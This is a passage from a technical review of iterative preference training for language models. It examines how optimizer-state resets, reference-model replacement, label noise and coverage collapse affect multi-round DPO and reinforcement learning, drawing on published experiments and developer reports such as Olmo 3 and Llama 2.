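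Gradient noise could make a larger difference. If the gradients from these tiny batches were pure noise, the oversized early steps after a full reset would make the total step length about 1.7 times what it would be with a settled optimizer in a 20-step cycle, and 1.2 times in an 80-step cycle. A full reset in every cycle could therefore have sped up a trait's growth somewhat, especially because these runs had no warm-up, but it could not have set the direction of that growth, which came from the preference pairs.

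Roe and colleagues recommend limiting the number of consecutive cycles, since restarting from the initial model removed the amplification. But restarting also discards what the model learned in earlier rounds, so a developer would have to keep the old preference pairs and train on them repeatedly.

### Overtraining on the first batch

A model could also respond poorly to later feedback because it trained too heavily on early data. In Liu and colleagues' priming test, a model that first trained 200 times on a single batch never caught up with a copy trained normally. Their main experiments used 8,000 mathematics problems in batches of 128, or about 63 updates per pass. If the priming test used the same settings, the model had about three times as many updates on the first batch as on all the data afterwards. Under their usual cosine schedule, the learning rate would have been falling for most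 of the later training. The damage outlasted one ordinary pass over the data, but more training might have repaired it.

The test also doesn't separate the effects of damaged weights from those of stale optimizer state. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, Adam's second-moment estimate would still include 94% of its value from the end of priming after 63 updates. Resuming training from a copy of the primed model with Adam's state cleared would help separate the two effects.

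The method that Liu and colleagues propose, LoRR, trains on each batch of prompts several times and pulls some of the weights back towards the initial model before each repetition. It adapts shrink and perturb, but uses the initial language model where Ash and Adams used random noise. If $d_k$ is the distance a weight has moved from its initial value after repetition $k$, and $u_k$ is the change made during that repetition, then

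$$d_k = a\,d_{k-1} + u_k.$$

They set $a$ to 0.5, so each pull halves all earlier movement. With three repetitions per batch, only an eighth of the change from one batch remains after the next. Even if every repetition moved a weight equally far in the same direction, the total movement could never exceed twice the movement from one repetition.

Whether such a pull would erase earlier alignment depends on which model is the anchor. If a developer applies it in round two and anchors to the model from before round one, three pulls remove seven eighths of what round one changed in the affected weights. If the anchor is the model from the end of round one, the pull protects that round's alignment and limits only the new learning. In either case, behaviour need not change in proportion to the weights. Liu and colleagues pulled only the matrices they call downstream projections, so the rest of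 each network kept its full changes.

Their anchor was a model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, so the pull moved the affected weights back towards the result of that training. They tested the resulting models on mathematics and general reasoning, but not on refusals or other aligned behaviour.

It is also unclear how much the pull contributed, because no reported run kept the repeated training but left out the pull. LoRR's ablation study, which removed parts of the method to see which ones matter, tested two other parts, mixing original responses into the data and adding a supervised loss. Each improved on plain DPO to some degree. Repeating the training two, three or five times per batch worked well, but ten repetitions gave poor results even with the pull, perhaps because the model overfitted the current batch.

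The gains were modest for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Its average score on six mathematics tests was 25.6% before training, 26.1% after one round of DPO, 27.2% after three, and 28.4% with LoRR. Nearly half of LoRR's advantage over three-round DPO came from one small competition test, where it scored 3.3 points higher, equivalent to one problem if the test has 30.

### Smaller gains in later rounds

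If early rounds damaged a model's ability to learn, later rounds should help less and less. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) report a pattern like this in *Sail into the Headwind*. They split about 61,000 prompts into three parts and ran a round of DPO on each, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.4% to 40.0%, then 42.2%, then 42.4%.

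Newer experiments show that later gains depend heavily on label quality. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, used a large reward model in place of human judgement to label the original preference pairs and score the final models. They trained a smaller preference model on those pairs and used it to label the responses generated in all three rounds. Fu and Xue instead flipped a random share of the labels in each round.

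The table gives scores before training and after each round. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Experiment | Measure | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashidinejad and Tian | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 33.4 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.4 |
| The same models | Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts | 23.0 | 31.6 | 37.8 | 38.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model with LoRR | Five mathematics tests | 34.4 | 42.1 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
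| Fu and Xue, no flipped labels | Win rate against the starting model | 50.0 | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| Fu and Xue, 10% flipped | The same | 50.0 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| Fu and Xue, 70% flipped | The same | 50.0 | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, no flipped labels | Average of two win rates | not given | 41.2 | 61.8 | 72.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 30% flipped | The same | not given | 40.9 | 44.2 | 54.4 |
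| Zhang and colleagues, 45% flipped | The same | not given | 19.3 | 12.8 | 11.3 |

Gains shrink in most rows with good labels, but this would happen even if nothing went wrong. Suppose a round of DPO trained perfectly on a reward $r$. The new policy would be

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

For a small step, the average reward then rises by roughly the variance of the reward among the model's responses, divided by $\beta$. If responses are either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0) and half are good, the variance is 0.25. Once 90% are good, the variance falls to 0.09, and the same amount of training raises the average reward by only about a third as much. The best and worst of a model's responses also become more alike, which makes labelling errors more likely.

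Rashidinejad and Tian provide further evidence for saturation. A single round of DPO on all the prompts brought the same starting model to 44.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 38.4% on Arena-Hard. Three rounds, each on a third of the prompts, brought it to 42.4% and 38.8%. The three-round run seems to have approached a limit set by the prompts, the reward model and the judge, since the single round did not get much further. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the single-round run could use up to three passes over the data.

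The other one-round comparison favoured more rounds. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary DPO on the original pairs reached 63.3%, compared with 72.7% after three rounds. The same reward determined both the training labels and the final scores in these experiments, whereas in the AlpacaEval test a reward model chose the preference pairs and GPT-4 judged the results. A model's reward-model score could therefore keep rising while its AlpacaEval score stayed flat.

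Label errors can explain the rows where scores fall. With 45% of labels flipped, the preference model Zhang and colleagues used was so inaccurate that iterative DPO did much worse than ordinary DPO on the same pairs (11.3% versus 37.6%). With 30% flipped, the second gain was larger than the first, so gains don't always shrink.

In the row with 70% flipped labels, most of the feedback favoured the worse response, so a model that followed it should have got worse. Its win rate dropped by 0.8 points in the first round, 2.5 in the second and 3.9 in the third. We wouldn't expect this if the model had lost plasticity and stopped responding to feedback. However, general damage to the model could cause similar drops, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

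Loss of plasticity is possible in the other rows, but there is little evidence for it. Gains shrank even under LoRR, which pulls the model towards its initial weights and is meant to preserve plasticity. A direct test would train the final and starting models on the same unrelated preferences, and none of these experiments did that.

Stale optimizer state is an even less likely cause of shrinking gains. Rashidinejad and Tian used batches of 128, so one pass over a third of their prompts took about 160 steps. If Adam's state had carried over at $\beta_2 = 0.999$, 85% of the old second moment would have remained after that pass. But if each round also replaced the reference, carry-over would have made the steps too big, which could explain a sudden fall better than a plateau.

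### How replacing the reference can keep learning going

A model can also stop learning because it no longer produces the responses it needs to learn from. Huang and colleagues study this problem in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own samples. They measure a policy's coverage by the expected number of samples needed to find an optimal response, averaged over prompts:

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right].$$

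Here $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of optimal responses to prompt $x$. A lower number means better coverage.

Coverage can get worse while the average reward improves. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of one sixth, a decent response has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of one half, and the remaining third is spread thinly across many responses with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.62. If each response has its own adjustable score, plain gradient ascent raises that score by the response's probability times its advantage over the average. With a learning rate of 1, one step raises the best response's score by about 0.064 and the decent one's by 0.142. Because probabilities must add up to one, the log-probability of the best response falls by about 0.018 while that of the decent one rises by 0.060, and the average reward increases.

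The effect can become extreme. Huang and colleagues prove that for any target $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, there is a problem where coverage starts at 6 or better but must deteriorate badly before the policy settles within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward. At its worst, coverage is

$$C_{\pi_t} = \exp\bigl(\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})\bigr),$$

and the number of steps is at least proportional to $C_{\pi_t}/(\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon})$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The symbol $\Theta$ means "of the same order as". Learning almost stops because the push on the best response is proportional to its own probability, which is now tiny.

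A penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't prevent coverage from collapsing. For the policy to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, the penalty's strength must be at most of order $\varepsilon$, and a penalty that weak has no real effect until coverage has already collapsed.

Reference resets avoid this because the penalty can stay strong while short moves add up from round to round. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $1/\eta$ is the strength of the penalty and every round trains perfectly, then after $t$ rounds

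$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{t\eta r(x,y)}, \qquad J^* - J(\pi_t) \le \frac{\log C_{\pi_0}}{\eta t},$$

where $J$ is the average reward and $J^*$ its maximum. The best responses gain the most in every round, so their probability never falls. If coverage starts at 6 and $\eta$ is 1, the policy is within 0.1 of the best reward after at most 18 rounds.

Even with small training errors, the final policy approaches the best reward nearly as fast as it would without them, provided every round ends close enough to its target. Under the same condition, for most prompts, every policy along the way gives an optimal response at least half as often as the starting model did. For one simplified version of PPO with reference resets, the number of steps grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$ instead of exponentially.

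Adam could shorten the stall, because it can take full-sized steps even when gradients are tiny, unless noise dominates the gradients. A full reset might help further by clearing the larger second moments left over from before the stall, but the theorem doesn't cover Adam.

DPO is less exposed to the problem in one respect, because its gradient on a given pair doesn't shrink when the preferred response is unlikely. But in iterative DPO, the model still has to generate a response before a judge can prefer it. With eight samples per prompt, a response with a probability of one sixth appears at least once for 77% of prompts. If its probability drops to one in a thousand, it appears for fewer than 1%. The model might then seem unable to learn from later feedback because that feedback rarely includes the response it should learn.

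### How a new reference can pass on errors

Fu and Xue have the opposite worry. If noisy labels have distorted a policy, making it the next reference builds the distortion into the next round. The formula for a perfectly trained round shows how this could happen. Suppose the labels in round $t$ reflect an imperfect reward $r_t$. If each round trains perfectly and its policy becomes the next reference, then after $T$ rounds

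$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r_1(x,y) + \dots + r_T(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Errors in the reward partly cancel if they differ from round to round, but if they recur, they add up as fast as the correct part of the reward. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues resemble the second case because one preference model labelled every round. The theory of Huang and colleagues doesn't cover this risk because it assumes the reward is correct.

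Resetting the reference model each round also weakens the penalty for leaving the original model. With the same reward in every round, three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ have the same ideal endpoint as one round at $\beta = 0.033$ with a fixed reference. This could make the model overconfident even if label errors are random. If one label in ten is wrong, the margin on an isolated pair settles at 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% preference. If the same comparison recurred in three rounds with a new reference each time, the margin relative to the original model could reach 6.6, which corresponds to a 99.9% preference.

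With 10% of labels flipped, the win rate fell in the third round, although the flips were new each round. Overconfidence may help explain this. The fall was larger on prompts from a different dataset, from 57.4% to 51.1%. With no flipped labels, the win rate on the original kind of prompt kept rising through all three rounds.

To make the reference more stable, the method that Fu and Xue propose averages the weights of all the policies so far:

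$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \sum_t \alpha_t\, \theta^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1.$$

It learns the coefficients $\alpha_t$ from preference pairs, with an extra term that discourages putting all the weight on one policy. The next table gives win rates after the third round with 10% of labels flipped.

| Reference for the next round | Win rate after round 3 |
|---|---|
| Latest policy | 59.7 |
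| Equal average of all policies so far | 63.7 |
| Learned average, without the extra term | 63.0 |
| Learned average, with the extra term | 68.4 |

Even an equal average prevented the late fall, which supports the idea that the latest policy was a poor reference. But label noise can't fully explain the benefit, because the learned average also did better when no labels were flipped (70.8% against 63.9%). Including older policies in the average also keeps the reference some distance behind the current policy. Pairs the model has already learned would then start the round with a positive margin, so gradients would jump less at the round boundary, which could account for part of the benefit.

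Fu and Xue did not test keeping the original reference throughout, so their results don't show whether a flawed new reference is worse than an outdated one. When half the labels were flipped, which leaves no information in the feedback, the learned average and the latest policy ended up about the same, at 50.1% and 49.0%.

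## What developers' reports and training code show

Developers rarely report what happened to Adam's state between rounds when they describe multi-round training. Most training tools restore the optimizer when resuming an interrupted run, but usually create a new one when starting a new run from saved weights. A full optimizer reset is therefore probably the usual practice, though often because it is the default rather than because developers chose it.

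### A chain of different stages

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of open language models. The family includes "Think" models, which reason at length before answering, and "Instruct" models, which answer directly. Both kinds go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and each stage starts from the weights of the previous one. The DPO prompts come mostly from the supervised data, but with new pairs of responses. DPO uses the model that enters the stage as its reference policy, while the reinforcement learning stage has no penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

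The order of training stages varies between developers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same three stages for the previous generation, whereas *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO and a further alignment stage at the end. These are chains of different training methods rather than repeated alignment rounds, but the developer still has to choose whether to reset the optimizer between stages.

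The settings listed for Olmo 3 include learning rates, schedules and batch sizes, but not the treatment of Adam's state. Carrying that state from one stage to the next would have been awkward. The 32-billion-parameter Think model that entered DPO was a weighted average of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates, and such an average has no Adam state of its own. The developers also switched programs between stages, running supervised fine-tuning in OLMo-core and reinforcement learning in Open Instruct. OLMo-core saves the optimizer along with the model, according to its *Source code for olmo_core.train.checkpoint*.

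Other parts of training also changed between stages. For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, the learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-5}$ in supervised fine-tuning, peaked at $8 \times 10^{-8}$ in DPO, and was $10^{-6}$ in reinforcement learning. Comparing the model before and after DPO therefore can't isolate the effect of any optimizer reset, because DPO also used a new loss, new responses and a learning rate 625 times lower.

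### What Olmo 3 lost between stages

The table shows how some scores of the 32-billion-parameter models changed. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit, and PopQA tests factual knowledge. The last column shows scores for Olmo 3.1 Think. Its developers extended the reinforcement learning run from 750 steps to 2,300.

| Model and test | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Extended run |
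|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| Think, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Think, PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Think, safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | none |
| Instruct, safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | none |

Some of these drops are larger than the variation between repeated evaluations of the same model, which was typically 0.9 points on IFEval, 1.2 on AlpacaEval and 0.2 on PopQA. The drop in IFEval after DPO is less certain, because another table in *Olmo 3* shows a fall from 83.7 to 82.3.

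The Think model's AlpacaEval scores are the most informative about resets. DPO raised the score by 9.5 points, the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning removed nearly half of that gain, and an extension of the same run removed the rest. The extension used the same data and a constant learning rate, so the model kept losing its gains from DPO without a new objective or a restarted schedule. An optimizer reset at the start of reinforcement learning would be a poor explanation for losses that continued long afterward.

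The developers identified one cause in tests on the 7-billion-parameter model. When they ran reinforcement learning only on precise instructions, IFEval scores rose and AlpacaEval scores fell. A mixture that also rewarded good chat responses kept AlpacaEval scores high, with a similar gain on IFEval. The developers also used a mixture for the final models, but this evidently did not prevent the loss in the larger one.

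In another comparison, the effect of further training depended heavily on the training signal. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint averaged 70.3 on ten tests. Further supervised training on the preferred responses lowered the average to 64.5. Starting from the same checkpoint, DPO on those responses, paired with worse ones from a much weaker model, raised it to 72.9.

Some evidence also counts against early lock-in. Reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps raised the supervised 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.1 to 71.9, and the DPO model's from 72.7 to 74.1. On IFEval, the DPO model started two points behind the supervised model and finished half a point behind. The extra round of preference training had not noticeably reduced what the model could learn next, although each figure comes from a single run.

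The Instruct models provide a stronger test of whether an early habit persists, though only for supervised training. The developers started them from the Think models, which had learned to write long reasoning traces. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the Think stage used 45.4 billion tokens and the Instruct stage used 3.4 billion. The resulting model still gave short answers, with none of the old format. In a test on an intermediate version, starting from the Think model also raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.8.

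### Repeated rounds of DPO

Developers who repeat DPO usually start each round from the latest weights and use that same model as the new reference. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) did this for three rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model, and *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues) did it for four rounds with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also updated both the weights and the reference in every round. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two rounds of DPO for a model that explains the internal features of other models, with the first-round model as the reference for the second.

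All four generated new responses with the latest model. Their prompts differed more. Pang and colleagues reused the same roughly 7,500 mathematics problems throughout, while Shen and colleagues had the model write new instructions for each round. The training settings in the first three list Adam or AdamW but don't specify whether the optimizer's state was kept or reset between rounds.

This omission matters more or less depending on the length of the rounds. Pang and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 steps per round, after which even a second moment with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ would retain less than 1% of its old value. They also trained every round twice, once to find the best number of steps on held-out problems and once with those problems included, so each round produced two Adam states to choose from. Shen and colleagues trained on 20,000 pairs in batches of 256, which makes a round about 78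 steps long. With carry-over at $\beta_2 = 0.999$, 92% of the old second moment would have remained at the end of the round. After a full reset, the unsettled first twenty steps would have made up a quarter of the round, though an eight-step warm-up would have reduced the effect of the worst ones.

Shen and colleagues also varied the number of rounds while keeping the total number of preference pairs constant. More, shorter rounds gave better results and more stable training. They attribute this to fresher responses and a more recent reference model, which is plausible. But each extra round also restarted the learning-rate schedule, and would have reset Adam if it was launched as a new run, so the experiment can't separate these effects.

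The clearest regression in these studies was in mathematics. The model that Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained improved on AlpacaEval 2.0 in every round, from 17.7% to 50.5%, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems went from 72.0% before training to 73.7% after the first round, 66.4% after the second and 65.8% after the third. Nearly all of the loss occurred in the second round, which was the first to use the model's own responses instead of existing ones and the first to penalize long responses. That round also used a new reference model. The researchers don't give a cause for the loss. The length penalty is an obvious candidate, since it could lead a model to write out less of its working.

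They added the penalty because ordinary iterative DPO made responses longer and longer. By the third round, responses were nearly three times as long as GPT-4's, with a good deal of repetition. The modified loss is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\Delta + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\bigr),$$

where $\Delta$ is the usual DPO margin, $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens, and $\alpha$ is 0.02. With this penalty, a new reference no longer gives every pair a factor of 0.5. A pair whose preferred response is 100 tokens longer starts at 0.12, and one whose preferred response is 100 tokens shorter starts at 0.88. The size and direction of the first gradients then depend on the lengths of the new responses, so a calculation based only on the old margins would misjudge the jump that reaches Adam.

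Shen and colleagues observed the same growth in length but suspected a different part of the loss. A model's own responses to one prompt tend to be similar, which makes them hard to rank, yet DPO still pushes them apart. They required a larger margin on pairs where the reference model already favours the preferred response. Both groups thus treated the regression as a problem with the loss and changed it. Fu and Xue instead changed the reference model, after plain iterative DPO's score in a comparison with GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7% to 23.4% between the second and third rounds.

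A result from robotics suggests that the accumulated data can matter more than the sequence of rounds. *ABot-ER* (2026) describes a vision-language model that went through six rounds of post-training. After each round, developers revised the data to address the model's weaknesses. They then trained the original checkpoint once on the resulting data, and it matched the six-round model's average over twelve tests with a fifth of the total training. This was not repeated preference training, and averages can hide losses on individual skills, but the result shows that carrying weights from one round to the next isn't always necessary.

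### How earlier developers handled the boundary

Some of the best-known pipelines restarted the weights between rounds. In Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, researchers updated their models about once a week. They added the newest human comparisons to the existing ones, trained new preference models on the mixture, and used those to train new policies. Old feedback therefore remained in the data even when training did not continue from the old policy.

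Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 describes the most often cited case of forgetting between rounds. Meta produced five successive versions of the chat model. In the early rounds, the developers sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one that a reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned on those answers. Up to the third version, they used only answers from the previous version. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. The developers then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reported, without giving figures, that this solved the problem.

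The explanation is credible because replay is a well-tested remedy, but the optimizer may also have contributed. Replaying old examples can restore a lost skill whatever caused the loss, and the developers identified the problem by reading outputs, not by comparing controlled runs.

For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds, each consisting of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The 2024 report describes the supervised stage as starting from the pretrained model, which suggests that each round restarted from those weights. The DPO stage mainly used the newest preference data, collected with the best models from earlier rounds. Meta also averaged models from different runs at each stage. As with Olmo 3, this would leave no single Adam state to carry over.

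DeepSeek-R1's development included both kinds of boundary. After a stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's researchers used the resulting model to generate training examples, then returned to the pretrained model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples before a second stage of reinforcement learning. In the related R1-Zero run, they replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Because this happened mid-run, Adam's state presumably carried over. But the penalty for moving away from the reference was very weak, so replacing it would have changed the gradients far less than it can in DPO.

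### Resuming a run and launching a new one

Developers often start a new round by loading only the model's weights. To continue a crashed run where it stopped, the training program also needs the full optimizer state and its position in the schedule.

Several tools treat resuming a run differently from starting a new one with a finished model. An older version of torchtune, a fine-tuning library from PyTorch, loads the optimizer state only if the user sets an option to resume. AWS's *Checkpointing and Fine-Tuning a Model with Model Parallelism* describes partial checkpoints for resuming a run and a full checkpoint for the finished model. Despite the name, starting from the full checkpoint does not load the optimizer state.

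The reference can also change by default. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) traces how LLaMA-Factory, a fine-tuning toolkit, runs DPO through Hugging Face's TRL library. If the user names no reference, the program freezes a copy of the policy at the start of DPO. The reference therefore resets when a developer starts round two from round one's weights without naming a reference.

These defaults make the large overshoot in the earlier calculations less likely, because a new run starts with both a new optimizer and a new reference. To produce the overshoot, a developer would have to load the old optimizer state deliberately, or keep one program running and replace the reference inside it.

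Some documentation, however, doesn't make clear whether the optimizer state is kept. In Fireworks' *Checkpoints and Resume*, rerunning a job from the same folder restores the weights and optimizer. Starting from another job's checkpoint loads its weights and sets the step to zero, but the page doesn't mention Adam's moments. An older Fireworks page describes the same option as loading the full resumable state, which would include the moments. The step is probably the training program's own count. If it were Adam's counter and the moments were kept, the first updates could be much too small.

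The documentation for Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, is contradictory about whether loading a checkpoint restores the optimizer. *TrainingClient* describes a function called `load_state` that loads only the weights and resets the optimizer. *Saving and Loading* describes a function of the same name that restores both, and recommends it for moving from supervised training to reinforcement learning. A developer following the second page could believe that Adam's state had carried over when it had not. The current reference marks the function as outdated, and *Manage Checkpoints* gives two replacements with clearer names, one that loads a checkpoint with the optimizer and one that loads it without. An experimenter could use that pair to create the two branches needed to test a reset.

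Developers who start from a model released by another organisation usually can't keep the optimizer state from its earlier training. Files meant for running a model contain only its weights, and Fireworks notes that its own checkpoints of this kind can't resume training. Pang and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 2 chat model and Shen and colleagues from a Mistral model, both already trained to follow instructions. Without the original optimizer files, their first round had to begin with a full reset. To study the effect of keeping the earlier optimizer state, they would have had to repeat the earlier training themselves.
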